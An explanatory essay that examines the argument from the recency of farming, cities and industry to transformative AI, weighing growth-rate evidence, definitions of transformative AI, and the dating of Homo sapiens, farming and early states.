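# Arguing from the shortness of civilisation to transformative AI: how the argument works and how to judge it

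## What the argument from human history says

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. People have farmed for roughly the last 11,500 years, less than 4 per cent of that time. Cities and states are younger still, and machine industry, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century, has existed for less than 0.1 per cent of the species' history. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from these proportions that the present is an extraordinary moment in the life of the species, that another change on the scale of farming or industry may be close, and that people who have known only the most recent part of this history are badly placed to imagine it. A timeline argument is any argument that draws a conclusion about present or future change from the shortness of settled life (living in one place all year).

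Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a very short version of the argument in *The "most important century" blog post series* on his blog, Cold Takes. He writes that more happened in the last few million years than in the several billion before them, and more in the last few hundred years than in the several million before those. If AI speeds things up again, the next few decades could be the most eventful of all. He does not define "eventful" there, but the evidence he presents alongside the claim is economic. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year throughout living memory, so this rate feels normal. A chart covering a longer period shows that growth at this rate is recent, and Karnofsky argues that it cannot last.

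Max Roser makes a similar case with a chart in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). The chart is a spiral that starts from the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and each turn covers 200,000 years. Twelve turns pass before anyone controls fire, and *Homo sapiens* has existed only for the last turn and a half. Roser unrolls the spiral into a line for the most recent 12,000 years, because agriculture, writing and the wheel would otherwise fall within 6 per cent of a single turn, and he stretches the line again from 1800 onwards. An appendix shows the same history on one even scale, which leaves the chart almost empty, with the inventions crammed into the right-hand corner. If that chart were one metre wide, everything since 1800 would fit within the thickness of a hair.

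The stretching makes recent change look slower than it was, so it doesn't exaggerate Roser's point. But the crowded corner alone cannot show that the percentage rate of growth has risen, because anything that grows by a constant percentage also piles up at the end of a linear chart. If the number of inventions had doubled every thousand years since the beginning, half of all inventions would always lie in the latest thousand years, and someone drawing the chart in 3000 BC would have produced the same crowded corner.

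The comparison is much older than the debate about AI. In *The New History*, the American historian James Harvey Robinson (1911) recorded telling the American Philosophical Society that people had lived on earth for perhaps 500,000 years, not 5,000, so that to a student of prehistory "all history is modern history". A decade later he compressed those 500,000 years into fifty, with a single generation acquiring the whole of civilisation and each year standing for ten thousand. The generation lives by hunting for forty-nine years and then begins to farm. Writing comes six months later, and by the end the printing press is a fortnight old and the steam engine less than a week old. (If the fifty years represented a species 300,000 years old, farming would begin nearly two years before the end instead of one, so the effect depends a good deal on the starting date.) Robinson wanted his readers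 to distrust inherited opinions; he was not forecasting an upheaval. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), fitted the history of the universe into one year and all of recorded history into its last ten seconds. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more intelligent than people, by describing how growth sped up from foraging to farming to industry.

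### The argument in steps

Writers seldom set the reasoning out in full. Written as a chain it runs roughly as follows.

1. Settled life is recent. Farming, cities, states and industry fill only the last few per cent of human existence.
2. Change has sped up over that time.
3. The present pace of change therefore has no precedent.
4. People form their expectations from their own lives and from written history, which are an unrepresentative slice of the whole.
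5. AI may bring the next transition on the scale of farming or industry.
6. People may therefore misjudge what it brings.

The argument's claims are more independent than its "therefores" imply. If archaeologists found that farming was twice as old as we think, change since 1800 would still have been just as fast. Even if the dates are right, they don't imply acceleration, since a species could take up farming late and then grow at the same slow rate ever after. Nor does growth being the fastest so far show that it will speed up further, since it could now be at its peak. Karnofsky's recap therefore needs the extra premise of another accelerator.

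The history people know may be a poor sample of the past 300,000 years and still be the best guide to the next twenty, just as someone forecasting next year's harvest does well to ignore the last Ice Age. Every claim about the past could be true and AI could still turn out to be one more large but ordinary technology. AI could also bring a transition because of how it is engineered, even if economic output had been flat for thousands of years. People who misjudge the future can expect too much change as well as too little.

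The argument is also in some tension with itself, because the present is supposed to be without precedent, yet farming and industry serve as precedents. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, relied on those precedents. Two such events had occurred in about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, so he thought it a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. Robinson, by contrast, thought the situation of 1911 so new that political and military precedents even a century old could be of no use, and he reported that few historians of his day would recommend historical analogies to anyone.

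One can reconcile the two halves by saying that new ways of living have arrived twice before, though change has never been this fast. That seems roughly right. But two cases are very few, and the more the present differs from 1750 or from the first farming villages, the less we can learn from those cases about a third.

### Growth rates and doubling times

"Change has sped up" can mean that more happens each year than the year before, or that the percentage rate of growth has risen. Much of the later dispute depends on this difference, so it helps to define the basic terms with an example.

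A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. At 2 per cent a year, doubling takes about 35 years. Under exponential growth the rate stays the same, so every doubling takes the same time. Under superexponential growth the rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two economies both start at 100 and reach 200 after 35 years, but in the second each doubling takes half as long as the previous one.

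| Size of the economy | Exponential: year reached | Superexponential: year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 35 | 35 |
| 400 | 70 | 52.5 |
| 800 | 105 | 61.25 |
| 1,600 | 140 | 65.6 |

The second economy completes any number of doublings before year 70, because its doubling times of 35, 17.5, 8.75 and so on never add up to more than 70 years. Mathematicians call a curve hyperbolic when it rises to infinity at a finite date in this way. No real economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve must stop describing the world before that date. A short record can't always show which kind of growth is under way, since someone who knew only the sizes at year 0 and year 35 could not tell the two economies apart.

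Cold Takes offers a mechanism that could produce the growth in the right-hand column. Suppose eight people live on eight units of food, and each has one idea that raises output by half. Together, the eight ideas multiply the food by about 25.6, to 205 units, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. Karnofsky thinks the economy ran on this loop for most of history. A couple of hundred years ago, in his view, extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous, and the pace of ideas stopped rising with output. AI that could automate research might restart the loop, since more resources would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. If he is right, the loop explains both the long acceleration and the steadier growth of recent decades. The forecast would then depend on what AI can do in research, and a longer timeline would not make up for a weakness there.

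Critics focus on the recent period, when growth has been steadier. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog post from around the end of 2025, shows world output over two thousand years and describes its growth as "hyper-exponential". It concludes that the coming decades look like a good candidate for the moment when society can afford to push AI over a critical threshold. A reader replied in the comments that the same data look different on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. On that scale, the reader saw several straight pieces and no smooth upward bend, with one straight line since 1950. The reader added that output on such a line eventually passes any bound, but that this is a much weaker claim than passing any bound by 2050.

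Karnofsky shows much the same straight line, also from about 1950, and treats it as the reason to look further back. The two sides therefore agree about the recent data but disagree about which period of history a forecaster should extrapolate from.

### Transformative AI

Timeline arguments use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would count as the next transition. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky defined it in 2016, "roughly and conceptually", as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The Agricultural Revolution is the change from foraging to farming, which began independently in several regions, and the Industrial Revolution is the change to machine production and sustained growth. Karnofsky chose these two because they came to mind first when he asked himself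 what the most significant developments in history had been.

The definition concerns only the size of AI's effect. It does not require consciousness or human-like breadth, so a system that excelled only in a few sciences could qualify. The claim that transformative AI will bring a huge transition is therefore true by definition. The substantive question is whether and when anyone will build such a system.

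Because so much was left to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which an AI could meet in any of these ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people come to regard as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
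- It could itself be the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Readers have still had trouble with the term. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across the rough definition understandably misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, don't make clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. It also finds that defining the term by economically useful work is no better, because this sets only a lower bound and nobody has said exactly which work counts.

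The test about jobs and wages concerns what a system can do, but a transition depends on how people use it. Regulation may slow that use, or the economy may hit another bottleneck once one job is automated. Second Thoughts grants these obstacles but replies that they hold only "for a while". The post imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, with no permits to obtain or jobs to protect, and doubling their number every year. After ten doublings there are ten million. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. The arithmetic is sound, but the scenario assumes machines that can already reproduce themselves far from any human industry, and much of a sceptic's doubt is about whether AI will lead to such machines.

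### Unprecedented, soon and beyond understanding

People who use the timeline often conflate the claims that the present is unprecedented, that the next transition will come soon, and that its consequences are beyond human understanding. Each can be true without the others.

Cold Takes has a good example of how our era could be extraordinary without giving anyone a reason to expect anything in particular by 2050. Suppose humanity spreads through the galaxy, but only starts 100,000 years from now. People alive today would still be among the first of an enormous number who will ever exist, and would live in the tiny stretch of time when the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to populated.

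To say that transformative AI will arrive "soon", a forecaster needs to attach a probability to a date. They might begin with the outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases rather than the details of this one. The result could serve as a prior, the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, but he did not base this on the history of farming and industry. He looked at surveys of experts, which he found weak, and gave more weight to detailed conversations with a few AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems.

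Second Thoughts separates the size of the change from its date even more sharply. The post asks what would follow from taking seriously what the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say about how much AI will change. Its author, who works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, considers massive change in the next few years unrealistic, but sees a strong case that within fifty years people will build AI that rates 10.0 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by impact. That rating is above agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and level with the rise of *Homo sapiens*. The case for that date rests on the curve of world output, the money now going into AI, and how far computing advanced in each quarter-century since 1950.

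The claim about understanding does not depend on when a technology arrives. Our World in Data observes that electric light would have been unimaginable to people in the Middle Ages, and this would have been true whether it was fifty or five hundred years away. Roser expects to see technologies in his own lifetime that he cannot imagine now, and he says many people lived to see both the first aeroplane flight and the Moon landing, 66 years apart. It is less clear how much such cases prove about foresight. The Ceres scenario was written by someone who admits to going "mindblind" when staring too long at the future it is set in, but only after working out how many robots there would be, how fast they would multiply, and which assumptions of present-day economics would fail.

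## Dating humans, farming, cities and states

A timeline argument calculates proportions by dividing one date by another, so an error in either date changes the result. Archaeologists know to within about a thousand years when farming began. The age of *Homo sapiens* is much less certain, partly because researchers disagree about which fossils belong to the species.

### The age of the species

The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, where miners broke into the deposit in 1960. Researchers first took the bones for African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, and a later attempt to date one of them directly gave about 160,000 years. After new excavations, *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) reported an age of 315,000 years, give or take 34,000, based on thermoluminescence,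 which measures how long ago a stone last lay in a fire.

The layer held the remains of at least five people. Their faces fall within the range of people alive today, but their braincases are long and low where ours are round. Hublin and colleagues think these people could have evolved into us through small changes, so any sharp boundary for "modern" humans depends on where the fossil record has gaps.

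Some researchers prefer a later starting point, the Omo I skeleton from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, which had usually been dated to about 197,000 years ago. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022) traced a layer of volcanic ash at the site to its source and dated the eruption. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* gives the skeleton a new minimum age of 233,000 years, with an uncertainty of 22,000. Aurélien Mounier, one of the team, told AFP (2022) that Omo I is the only one of these early fossils with all the physical features of modern people, and that he finds Jebel Irhoud less convincing as an ancestor. If the species began at Omo Kibish's minimum age, farming fills 4.9 per cent of its history. If it began at Jebel Irhoud, the share is between 3.3 and 4.1 per cent, given the stated uncertainty in that site's date.

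The finds of 2025 and 2026 have mostly changed what we know about our species' ancestors. In *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) described jaws, teeth and vertebrae, about 773,000 years old, from a cave in Casablanca. They place these hominins near the base of our lineage, around the time it separated from the Neanderthal lineage. In Reuters' *Fossils Found in Morocco May Be Close Homo Sapiens Ancestor* (2026), Hublin was cautious about calling them the last common ancestor. The article still lists the Jebel Irhoud fossils as the oldest known *Homo sapiens*.

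A claim based on a skull from China is shakier. In 2025 Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum argued from a reconstruction of the skull, Yunxian 2, that human lineages had split by a million years ago. A few months later, Live Science's *'Absolute surprise'* reported that another team had dated the Yunxian skulls to about 1.77 million years ago and classed them as *Homo erectus*, a much older species. Neither result dates the first *Homo sapiens*. But if we count from when our lineage split from the Neanderthals', which genetic estimates put at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago, farming fills only about 1.5 to 2 per cent of the time since.

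Genetic evidence makes it even harder to choose a single starting point. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) analysed one genome from each of 26 present-day populations in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*. A history with two ancestral groups explained the data much better than a history with one. In the two-group history, the groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. One group contributed roughly 80 per cent of our ancestry and the other roughly 20 per cent.

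Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa*, also found two or more ancestral populations, but theirs exchanged migrants for hundreds of thousands of years and so stayed similar. They put the earliest split between groups living today at only 120,000 to 135,000 years ago. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, put that split at 240,000 to 310,000 years ago. They used the remains of southern Africans who lived before large migrations mixed the continent's populations, which seems an advantage. They warn, though, that the dates still depend on assumed mutation rates and generation lengths.

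The merger that Cousins and colleagues infer happened close to the date of the Jebel Irhoud fossils, and this match makes 300,000 years look better supported than it is. Ragsdale and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the early African fossils belonged to our ancestors or to a local group that left no living descendants. There was also later mixing. Hamit (2026), in *DNA study finds traces of 2 'ghost' human lineages*, reported that every modern genome gets 0.5 to 1 per cent of its DNA from an unknown group that had branched off about 800,000 years ago. So 300,000 years is a reasonable convention, but the species probably didn't begin at any single moment.

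### Behavioural modernity

Some authors avoid this problem by starting from behaviour. Archaeologists use "behavioural modernity" to mean a set of habits that includes art, ornaments, long-distance exchange, varied tools and, presumably, full language. Evidence of these habits becomes much more common about 50,000 years ago, especially in Europe. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic change in the brain caused this shift, which Jared Diamond called the Great Leap Forward in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). If people before then could not have invented farming, we learn little from the 250,000 years in which they didn't.

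Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the leap in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that the habits had appeared in Africa one at a time, over a very long period, and that the late revolution was partly an illusion that arose because archaeologists had dug much more in Europe. Later finds have mostly supported them. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved ochre about 75,000 years ago, and people in Morocco made shell beads more than 140,000 years ago. Doncaster, in *Timeline of the Human Condition*, lists the long-distance transport of obsidian and pigment in Kenya 320,000 years ago and a zigzag that *Homo erectus* scratched on a shell 500,000 years ago.

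The genetic dates also count against a sudden change in the brain. Even on the latest estimated date, the ancestors of some southern Africans separated from everyone else at least 70,000 years before the supposed leap, yet people everywhere have language and art. A mutation that caused the leap would have had to spread between populations that exchanged few migrants. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that people already had the ability before these populations separated.

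None of this proves that someone at Jebel Irhoud could have learned to farm. Hublin and colleagues note that the braincase and genes affecting brain development kept evolving over the past 300,000 years. A starting date between 300,000 and 100,000 years ago is easy to defend on behavioural grounds, while 50,000 years ago is harder to defend but useful as an extreme for testing how much the argument depends on the starting date.

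### Villages before farms, and farms before crops

People settled down before they farmed. At Ohalo II, on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, foragers built brush huts about 23,000 years ago, gathered wild cereals and may have stayed all year. The evidence of settled life is better for the Natufians, who built stone-walled houses in the Levant from about 15,000 years ago. Lior Weissbrod and colleagues (2017) found that house mice came to outnumber a wild relative in the early layers of Natufian settlements. House mice do better than this relative where people stay put but not where people come and go, so the Natufians were probably living there for long stretches.

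Farming started around the same time as the warm, stable climate of the past 11,700 years. From about 11,500 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to western Iran, were sowing and harvesting cereals that were still wild in form. Domestication, the genetic change that makes a plant depend on people, came later. Wild wheat drops its seed when ripe, so harvesting the ears and sowing the collected seed favours plants that keep their seed. Eventually the crop can no longer spread by itself.

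Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies (1990) experimented with wild wheat and calculated that this change could take less than two centuries, but archaeological remains show that it was much slower. Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox (2006) found that wheat that held its seed replaced the wild type gradually, over more than a thousand years, and later work by Dorian Fuller and others raised the estimate to two or three thousand. At Tianluoshan in eastern China, Fuller and colleagues (2009) found that the share of rice plants with the domestic trait rose from 27 to 39 per cent in 300 years, too slowly for any farmer to have seen much change in a lifetime.

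Greger Larson and colleagues (2014) counted at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, including China, Mexico, the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America. Most of these cases came thousands of years after the Fertile Crescent's. These independent origins matter for the timeline argument because they make farming look less like a fluke.

Oddly, though, they all did so in the last few per cent of the species' history. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001) proposed that ice-age climates were too dry, too variable and too poor in carbon dioxide for farming to be worthwhile. If they are right, farming came late partly because of the climate, and its lateness is weaker evidence that human knowledge had been building up slowly towards a threshold.

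### What counts as a city or a state

Several thousand people may have lived at Çatalhöyük in Turkey about 9,000 years ago, in houses packed so tightly that they walked across the roofs and climbed in by ladder. Ian Kuijt and Arkadiusz Marciniak (2024) argue that 600 to 800 people is more likely, because the usual estimates assume too many houses were in use at once. Archaeologists have found no palace, no central store and little sign of specialised work there, so most call it a large village or a town.

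The Trypillia sites in Ukraine, about 6,000 years old, are harder to classify. The largest covers about 320 hectares, with houses in rings around an open centre. Some archaeologists think more than 10,000 people lived at a site like this. John Chapman and Bisserka Gaydarska have suggested that at one of them, Nebelivka, most people came only for seasonal gatherings. Uruk, in southern Iraq, was a city by almost any definition. By about 5,200 years ago it covered around 250 hectares and had tens of thousands of residents, monumental temples and specialised workshops, and the surrounding countryside supplied it.

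If size alone defines a city, the Trypillia sites count, and perhaps Çatalhöyük does too. V. Gordon Childe's *The Urban Revolution* (1950) lists ten criteria, including full-time specialists, taxes, monumental buildings and writing, which point to Uruk as the first city. The first city appeared about 9,000 years ago (3 per cent of our species' history) if it was Çatalhöyük, or about 5,500 years ago (1.8 per cent) if it was Uruk.

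States are even harder to date, because authority leaves few direct remains. Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, which archaeologists can't observe directly. Henry Wright and Gregory Johnson (1975) looked for at least three levels of officials, which they inferred from the sizes of settlements and the seals that administrators used. By this test, states appeared in the region some centuries before writing. The earliest writing, at Uruk about 5,300 years ago, consists mainly of accounts of grain, animals and labour, so it is good evidence that an administration existed. But writing can't be a requirement for a state, since the Inca ran an empire using knotted cords to keep records.

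### The shares

The table uses 15,000 years ago for the first villages, 11,500 for farming, 6,000 for cities (a generous date, which includes Trypillia), 5,300 for states and 250 for industry. Each column divides these figures by the number of years since a different starting date.

| Began, years ago | Share if humans began 300,000 years ago | Share if 233,000 | Share if 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
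| Villages, 15,000 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 30% |
| Farming, 11,500 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 23% |
| Cities, 6,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 12% |
| States, 5,300 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Industry, 250 | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.5% |

Moving the start of the human record from 300,000 to 50,000 years ago multiplies every share by six. No dispute about the date of the first farm, city or state changes the shares nearly as much. "The last few per cent" fairly describes settled life if one counts from the fossils, but not if one counts from a late behavioural revolution, because farming would then fill nearly a quarter of the record. An author who says "humans like us" and uses the 300,000-year figure is assuming an answer to the question of when modern behaviour began, on which Klein and McBrearty disagreed.

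The order and spacing of the milestones depend less on the start date. With the early start, 288,500 years pass before farming, then 11,250 before industry, then 250 to the present. The late start shortens the first interval to 38,500 years and leaves the others unchanged. Either way, each interval is much shorter than the one before. But the intervals also depend on which milestones are chosen, and leaving out industry or adding the control of fire would change them. The shares also measure calendar time, and they would look very different if each period were weighted by the number of people who lived in it.

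### Was there a single ladder?

Lists like the one in the table suggest a sequence in which people forage, then farm, then build cities and submit to states. The historian Ian Morris describes this sequence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. He says that to multiply their economy thirtyfold, ice-age foragers would have had to give up small mobile bands with little hierarchy and settle in farming villages, after which chiefs and eventually kings would follow. He expects our own preconceptions to be overturned "just as abruptly as they were during the Agricultural Revolution".

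Archaeological evidence indicates that domestication took about three thousand years, so whether it happened "abruptly" depends on the timescale. That is about 1 per cent of the time before farming, so the change looks like a step on a chart of the whole species' history. For the people involved, it lasted more than a hundred generations. Anyone who uses farming as a precedent for a sudden upheaval from AI needs to say which timescale they mean.

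In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott dated the first small, walled, tax-collecting states in Mesopotamia to about 5,100 years ago, more than four thousand years after people there had both crops and permanent settlements. He explained the delay by arguing that states needed grain in particular. Grain ripens at a known time, above ground, where a tax collector can see it, and it is easy to measure, store and carry away. He also argued that the early states were fragile and that their subjects often left when they could.

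Scott's argument about grain has since gained support. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) compared societies across the world and found that growing cereals, rather than roots and tubers, predicted hierarchy, while more productive land did not. Other parts of the book are more speculative, and Scott described himself as a trespasser in the field. The historian Samuel Moyn thought he romanticised life outside the state, but that is mainly a criticism of Scott's values, not his chronology. A more damaging objection is that villages grew, temples got larger and some families became more important than others during those four thousand years, so the gap may simply be how long it takes to build a state from farming villages. On that reading, the sequence of stages from farming to states still holds, but with long gaps between them.

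Sungir, a burial site east of Moscow, is a problem for the order of the rungs. Foragers buried several of their dead there about 32,000 years ago (later radiocarbon dating suggests nearer 34,000), with thousands of ivory beads and spears made from straightened mammoth tusks. Two of the dead were children, too young to have earned such treatment. Morris tells 80,000 Hours that if the graves dated from 2000 BC, anyone would take them for those of a powerful chief and his family. He calls such finds a real but very rare challenge to evolutionary theories of society.

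In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that foragers experimented with many political arrangements and often changed them with the seasons. On the North American plains, for example, the Cheyenne and Lakota appointed police for the buffalo hunt who could whip offenders or destroy their property. The police lost this power when the hunt ended. A group that lived this way could leave rich graves or large monuments without ever having had permanent rulers. Graeber and Wengrow also point out that some of the richest ice-age burials contain people with unusual bodies, which suggests that the honour need not have come from inherited rank.

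Graeber and Wengrow also collect cases of people giving up farming or cities. In Britain, farmers largely stopped growing cereals about 5,300 years ago and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle. Their descendants built Stonehenge. Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis, grew rapidly after about AD 1050 and was empty by 1400. The peoples who later lived in the wider region governed themselves largely through councils. Graeber and Wengrow treat the Trypillia sites as evidence that thousands of people could live together without kings.

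Their critics object to both the evidence and the inference. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Digging for Utopia* (2021), found several places where they are more certain than the archaeologists they cite. The absence of a palace, for instance, doesn't show that nobody ruled. Morris, reviewing the book in *Against Method* (2022), complained that exceptions cannot refute a general pattern unless someone also counts the cases that fit. Walter Scheidel, in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), argued that the broad pattern survives, because farming eventually supported larger populations and states, which displaced most of the alternatives.

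Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) coded 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years for features such as population, levels of government, writing and money. The features rose and fell together so closely that a single scale of complexity captured about three-quarters of the variation. This is good evidence that large societies resemble one another. It does not show that every society becomes more complex, and large literate states leave the kind of records that are easiest to code.

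States also took a very long time to reach most of the planet. Scott estimated that until about four hundred years ago a third of the globe still belonged to foragers, herders and shifting cultivators, and that many people might never have met a tax collector. That third is a share of land, however, and in 1600 Ming China and Mughal India alone probably held close to half of the world's people. The date of 5,300 years ago for the first states applies to a few river valleys, and a few centuries ago is more accurate for much of the world's land.

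This history weakens the use of farming as a precedent for AI, but not the claim that settled life is recent. If anything, it makes states more recent for most places. It also doesn't show that growth failed to speed up, since world totals can accelerate while particular societies stall or collapse. The transition to farming was slow for those living through it, it may have needed a change of climate, and some people who tried farming gave it up. That it happened in many regions does suggest that something pushed people towards farming once conditions allowed. But the later steps were far from automatic, and a sequence that took thousands of years to get from crops to states gives little reason to think that another step must exist, or that it would be near.

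## Choosing a measure: years, lifetimes, people or events

The shares so far are measured in calendar years. One can also measure the same history in lifetimes, people born, points on a development index, or important events. The time since farming began is a small share of human history in some units and most of it in others.

### Years and lifetimes

If a day represents the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, each hour represents 12,500 years. The first villages appear at 22:48, farming at about 23:05, cities at 23:31 and states just before 23:35. Industry starts 72 seconds before midnight, and someone who is now 80 was born 23 seconds before midnight. These times, like the shares, depend on the starting date. If the day began 50,000 years ago instead, farming would start shortly before 18:30.

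The American writer Alvin Toffler measured history in lifetimes in *Future Shock* (1970). He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of roughly 62 years each. People spent the first 650 in caves, he wrote. They had writing only in the last 70, large numbers of them saw print only in the last six, and they used electric motors only in the last two. Most of the goods in daily use were developed in the 800th, the present one. Toffler inferred that this lifetime broke sharply with all earlier experience, and that people would suffer from "future shock", the stress and disorientation caused by too much change in too short a time.

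Dividing every period by 62 leaves every share as it was. Counted from 300,000 years ago there are about 4,800 lifetimes, of which farming fills 185 and industry four, the same proportions as before. What lifetimes add is a comparison between the speed of a change and the time a person has to adapt to it. The domestication of cereals took around 48 of Toffler's lifetimes, so hardly anyone had to adapt to it, whereas the first aeroplane flight and the Moon landing were little more than one lifetime apart. (The 650 lifetimes in caves are doubtful. Many foragers lived in the open, but caves preserve what people leave behind, so archaeologists find more of it there.)

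### People

Since 1995, the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a research organisation in Washington, has estimated how many people have ever been born. The 2022 figures in its *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* put the total at 117 billion births, including 9 billion before 8000 BC. The table shows these figures alongside those for the other units.

| Period | Years | Share of years | Lifetimes of 62 years | Share of births |
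|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 288,500 | 96.2% | 4,653 | 7.7% |
| Farming, before industry | 11,250 | 3.8% | 181 | 75.7% |
| Since industry began | 250 | 0.08% | 4 | 16.6% |

(PRB's periods change at 8000 BC and 1750, so the births don't line up perfectly with the years, but the difference is small.)

More than nine in ten births therefore fall in the period since farming began, which is only 4 per cent of the total time. This result depends heavily on assumptions, because no demographic data exist for over 99 per cent of that time. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BC and puts the population at 2 million in 50,000 BC, 5 million in 8000 BC and 300 million in AD 1. Between these dates it generally assumes steady growth and multiplies the average population by a birth rate, set at 80 per 1,000 people a year until AD 1. For the earliest stretch, Kaneda and Haub (2021), who produced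 the estimate, took a figure of around 8 billion births from the scholar Dudley Poston.

The total depends on the method and the assumptions. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applied two methods to an older set of figures and got 93 billion and more than 140 billion. It also notes that estimates of the population in AD 1 range from 170 million to 300 million. The assumed birth rate of 80 per 1,000 may also be too high, since it implies a life expectancy at birth of only about 12 years. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007) found life expectancies at birth of 21 to 37 years among recent foragers.

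PRB's table also seems to contain a mistake. The edition published in 2018 started with two people in 50,000 BC and counted 1,137,789,769 births from then until 8000 BC. The current edition has 2 million people in 50,000 BC but gives exactly the same number of births for that period. At PRB's birth rate, a population growing steadily from 2 to 5 million over those 42,000 years would have had about 11 billion births. Correcting this raises the total to 127 billion and lowers the share born since farming began from 92 to 85 per cent.

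The broad result holds even if early populations were far larger than PRB assumes. If 2 million people had been alive at all times from 300,000 years ago until 50,000 BC, about two-thirds of all births would still fall after farming began.

The claim that people were foragers "for most of human existence" is therefore true if we count calendar years, but probably false if we count people. Someone picked at random from everyone ever born would most likely have come from a farming society before 1750. Not everyone born after 8000 BC lived by farming, but foragers were thinly spread. Counting years lived instead of births puts a larger share in recent times, because people now live longer. On PRB's figures, roughly 30 per cent of all years lived fall after 1750.

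Counting people also suggests that population growth explains part of the speed-up. If every billion people produced the same number of inventions, most inventions would come after farming began and about a sixth after 1750, without people becoming more inventive. The rise in inventions per year would still be a real change.

### Points on an index

The historian Ian Morris built an index of social development for *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) to compare East and West. He scored each region on four traits: energy captured per person, social organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), capacity for war, and information technology. The leading region in the year 2000 gets 250 points for each trait, and all other scores are proportional to that. Tokyo, with nearly 27 million people, gets the full 250 points for social organisation, so ancient Rome, with a million, gets about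 9.

On this scale, the West's score rises from about 4 points in 14,000 BC to 43 at the height of the Roman Empire. It then falls for centuries before reaching about 50 in 1800, 170 in 1900 and 906 in 2000.

Morris told 80,000 Hours that he extended the lines for East and West mainly to see when the East would catch up, and got the year 2103. He was surprised that they met at around 5,000 points, which meant four times as much change in a century as since the end of the Ice Age. The lines must be straight on a logarithmic scale, although he spoke of projecting the trends "linearly". Adding as many points as the West gained in the twentieth century would bring it to only about 1,640 in 2100, whereas multiplying its score by 5.3 again, as happened in the twentieth century, gives about 4,800.

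The projection depends heavily on which traits Morris chose and how he weighted them. About two-thirds of the West's gain between 1900 and 2000 came from war and information technology, and in both he had to judge how many times more powerful the weapons or computers of 2000 were than what people had in 1900. Energy per person, which is much easier to estimate, rose only two and a half times. For the ancient world the index mainly measures energy, which accounts for nearly 80 per cent of Rome's score. The index also follows the most developed core of each region, so it is a poor guide to ordinary lives elsewhere.

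It is also hard to say what a score of 5,000 points would mean. If the four traits contributed equally, the largest city would have more than 130 million people. Morris rejects this reading, arguing that nobody could reach such a score by enlarging the present world, any more than ice-age foragers could have reached ours by enlarging theirs. He may be right, but then the index measures the size of the change and gives almost no information about what would change.

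Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used Morris's index at the start of *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a book about the economics of digital technology. Their chart is almost flat for thousands of years, then turns sharply upwards with the steam engine. They argue that computers are now boosting mental power as the steam engine boosted muscle power.

Growth did speed up sharply at this corner, although an ordinary vertical scale exaggerates the change, as Morris points out. The West's score grew by less than 20 per cent in total between the Roman peak and 1800, then by over 1 per cent a year in the nineteenth century. The argument is weaker when it moves from steam to computers, because information technology is one of the four traits that make up the score. Better computers therefore raise the score by definition, whether or not they change how people live.

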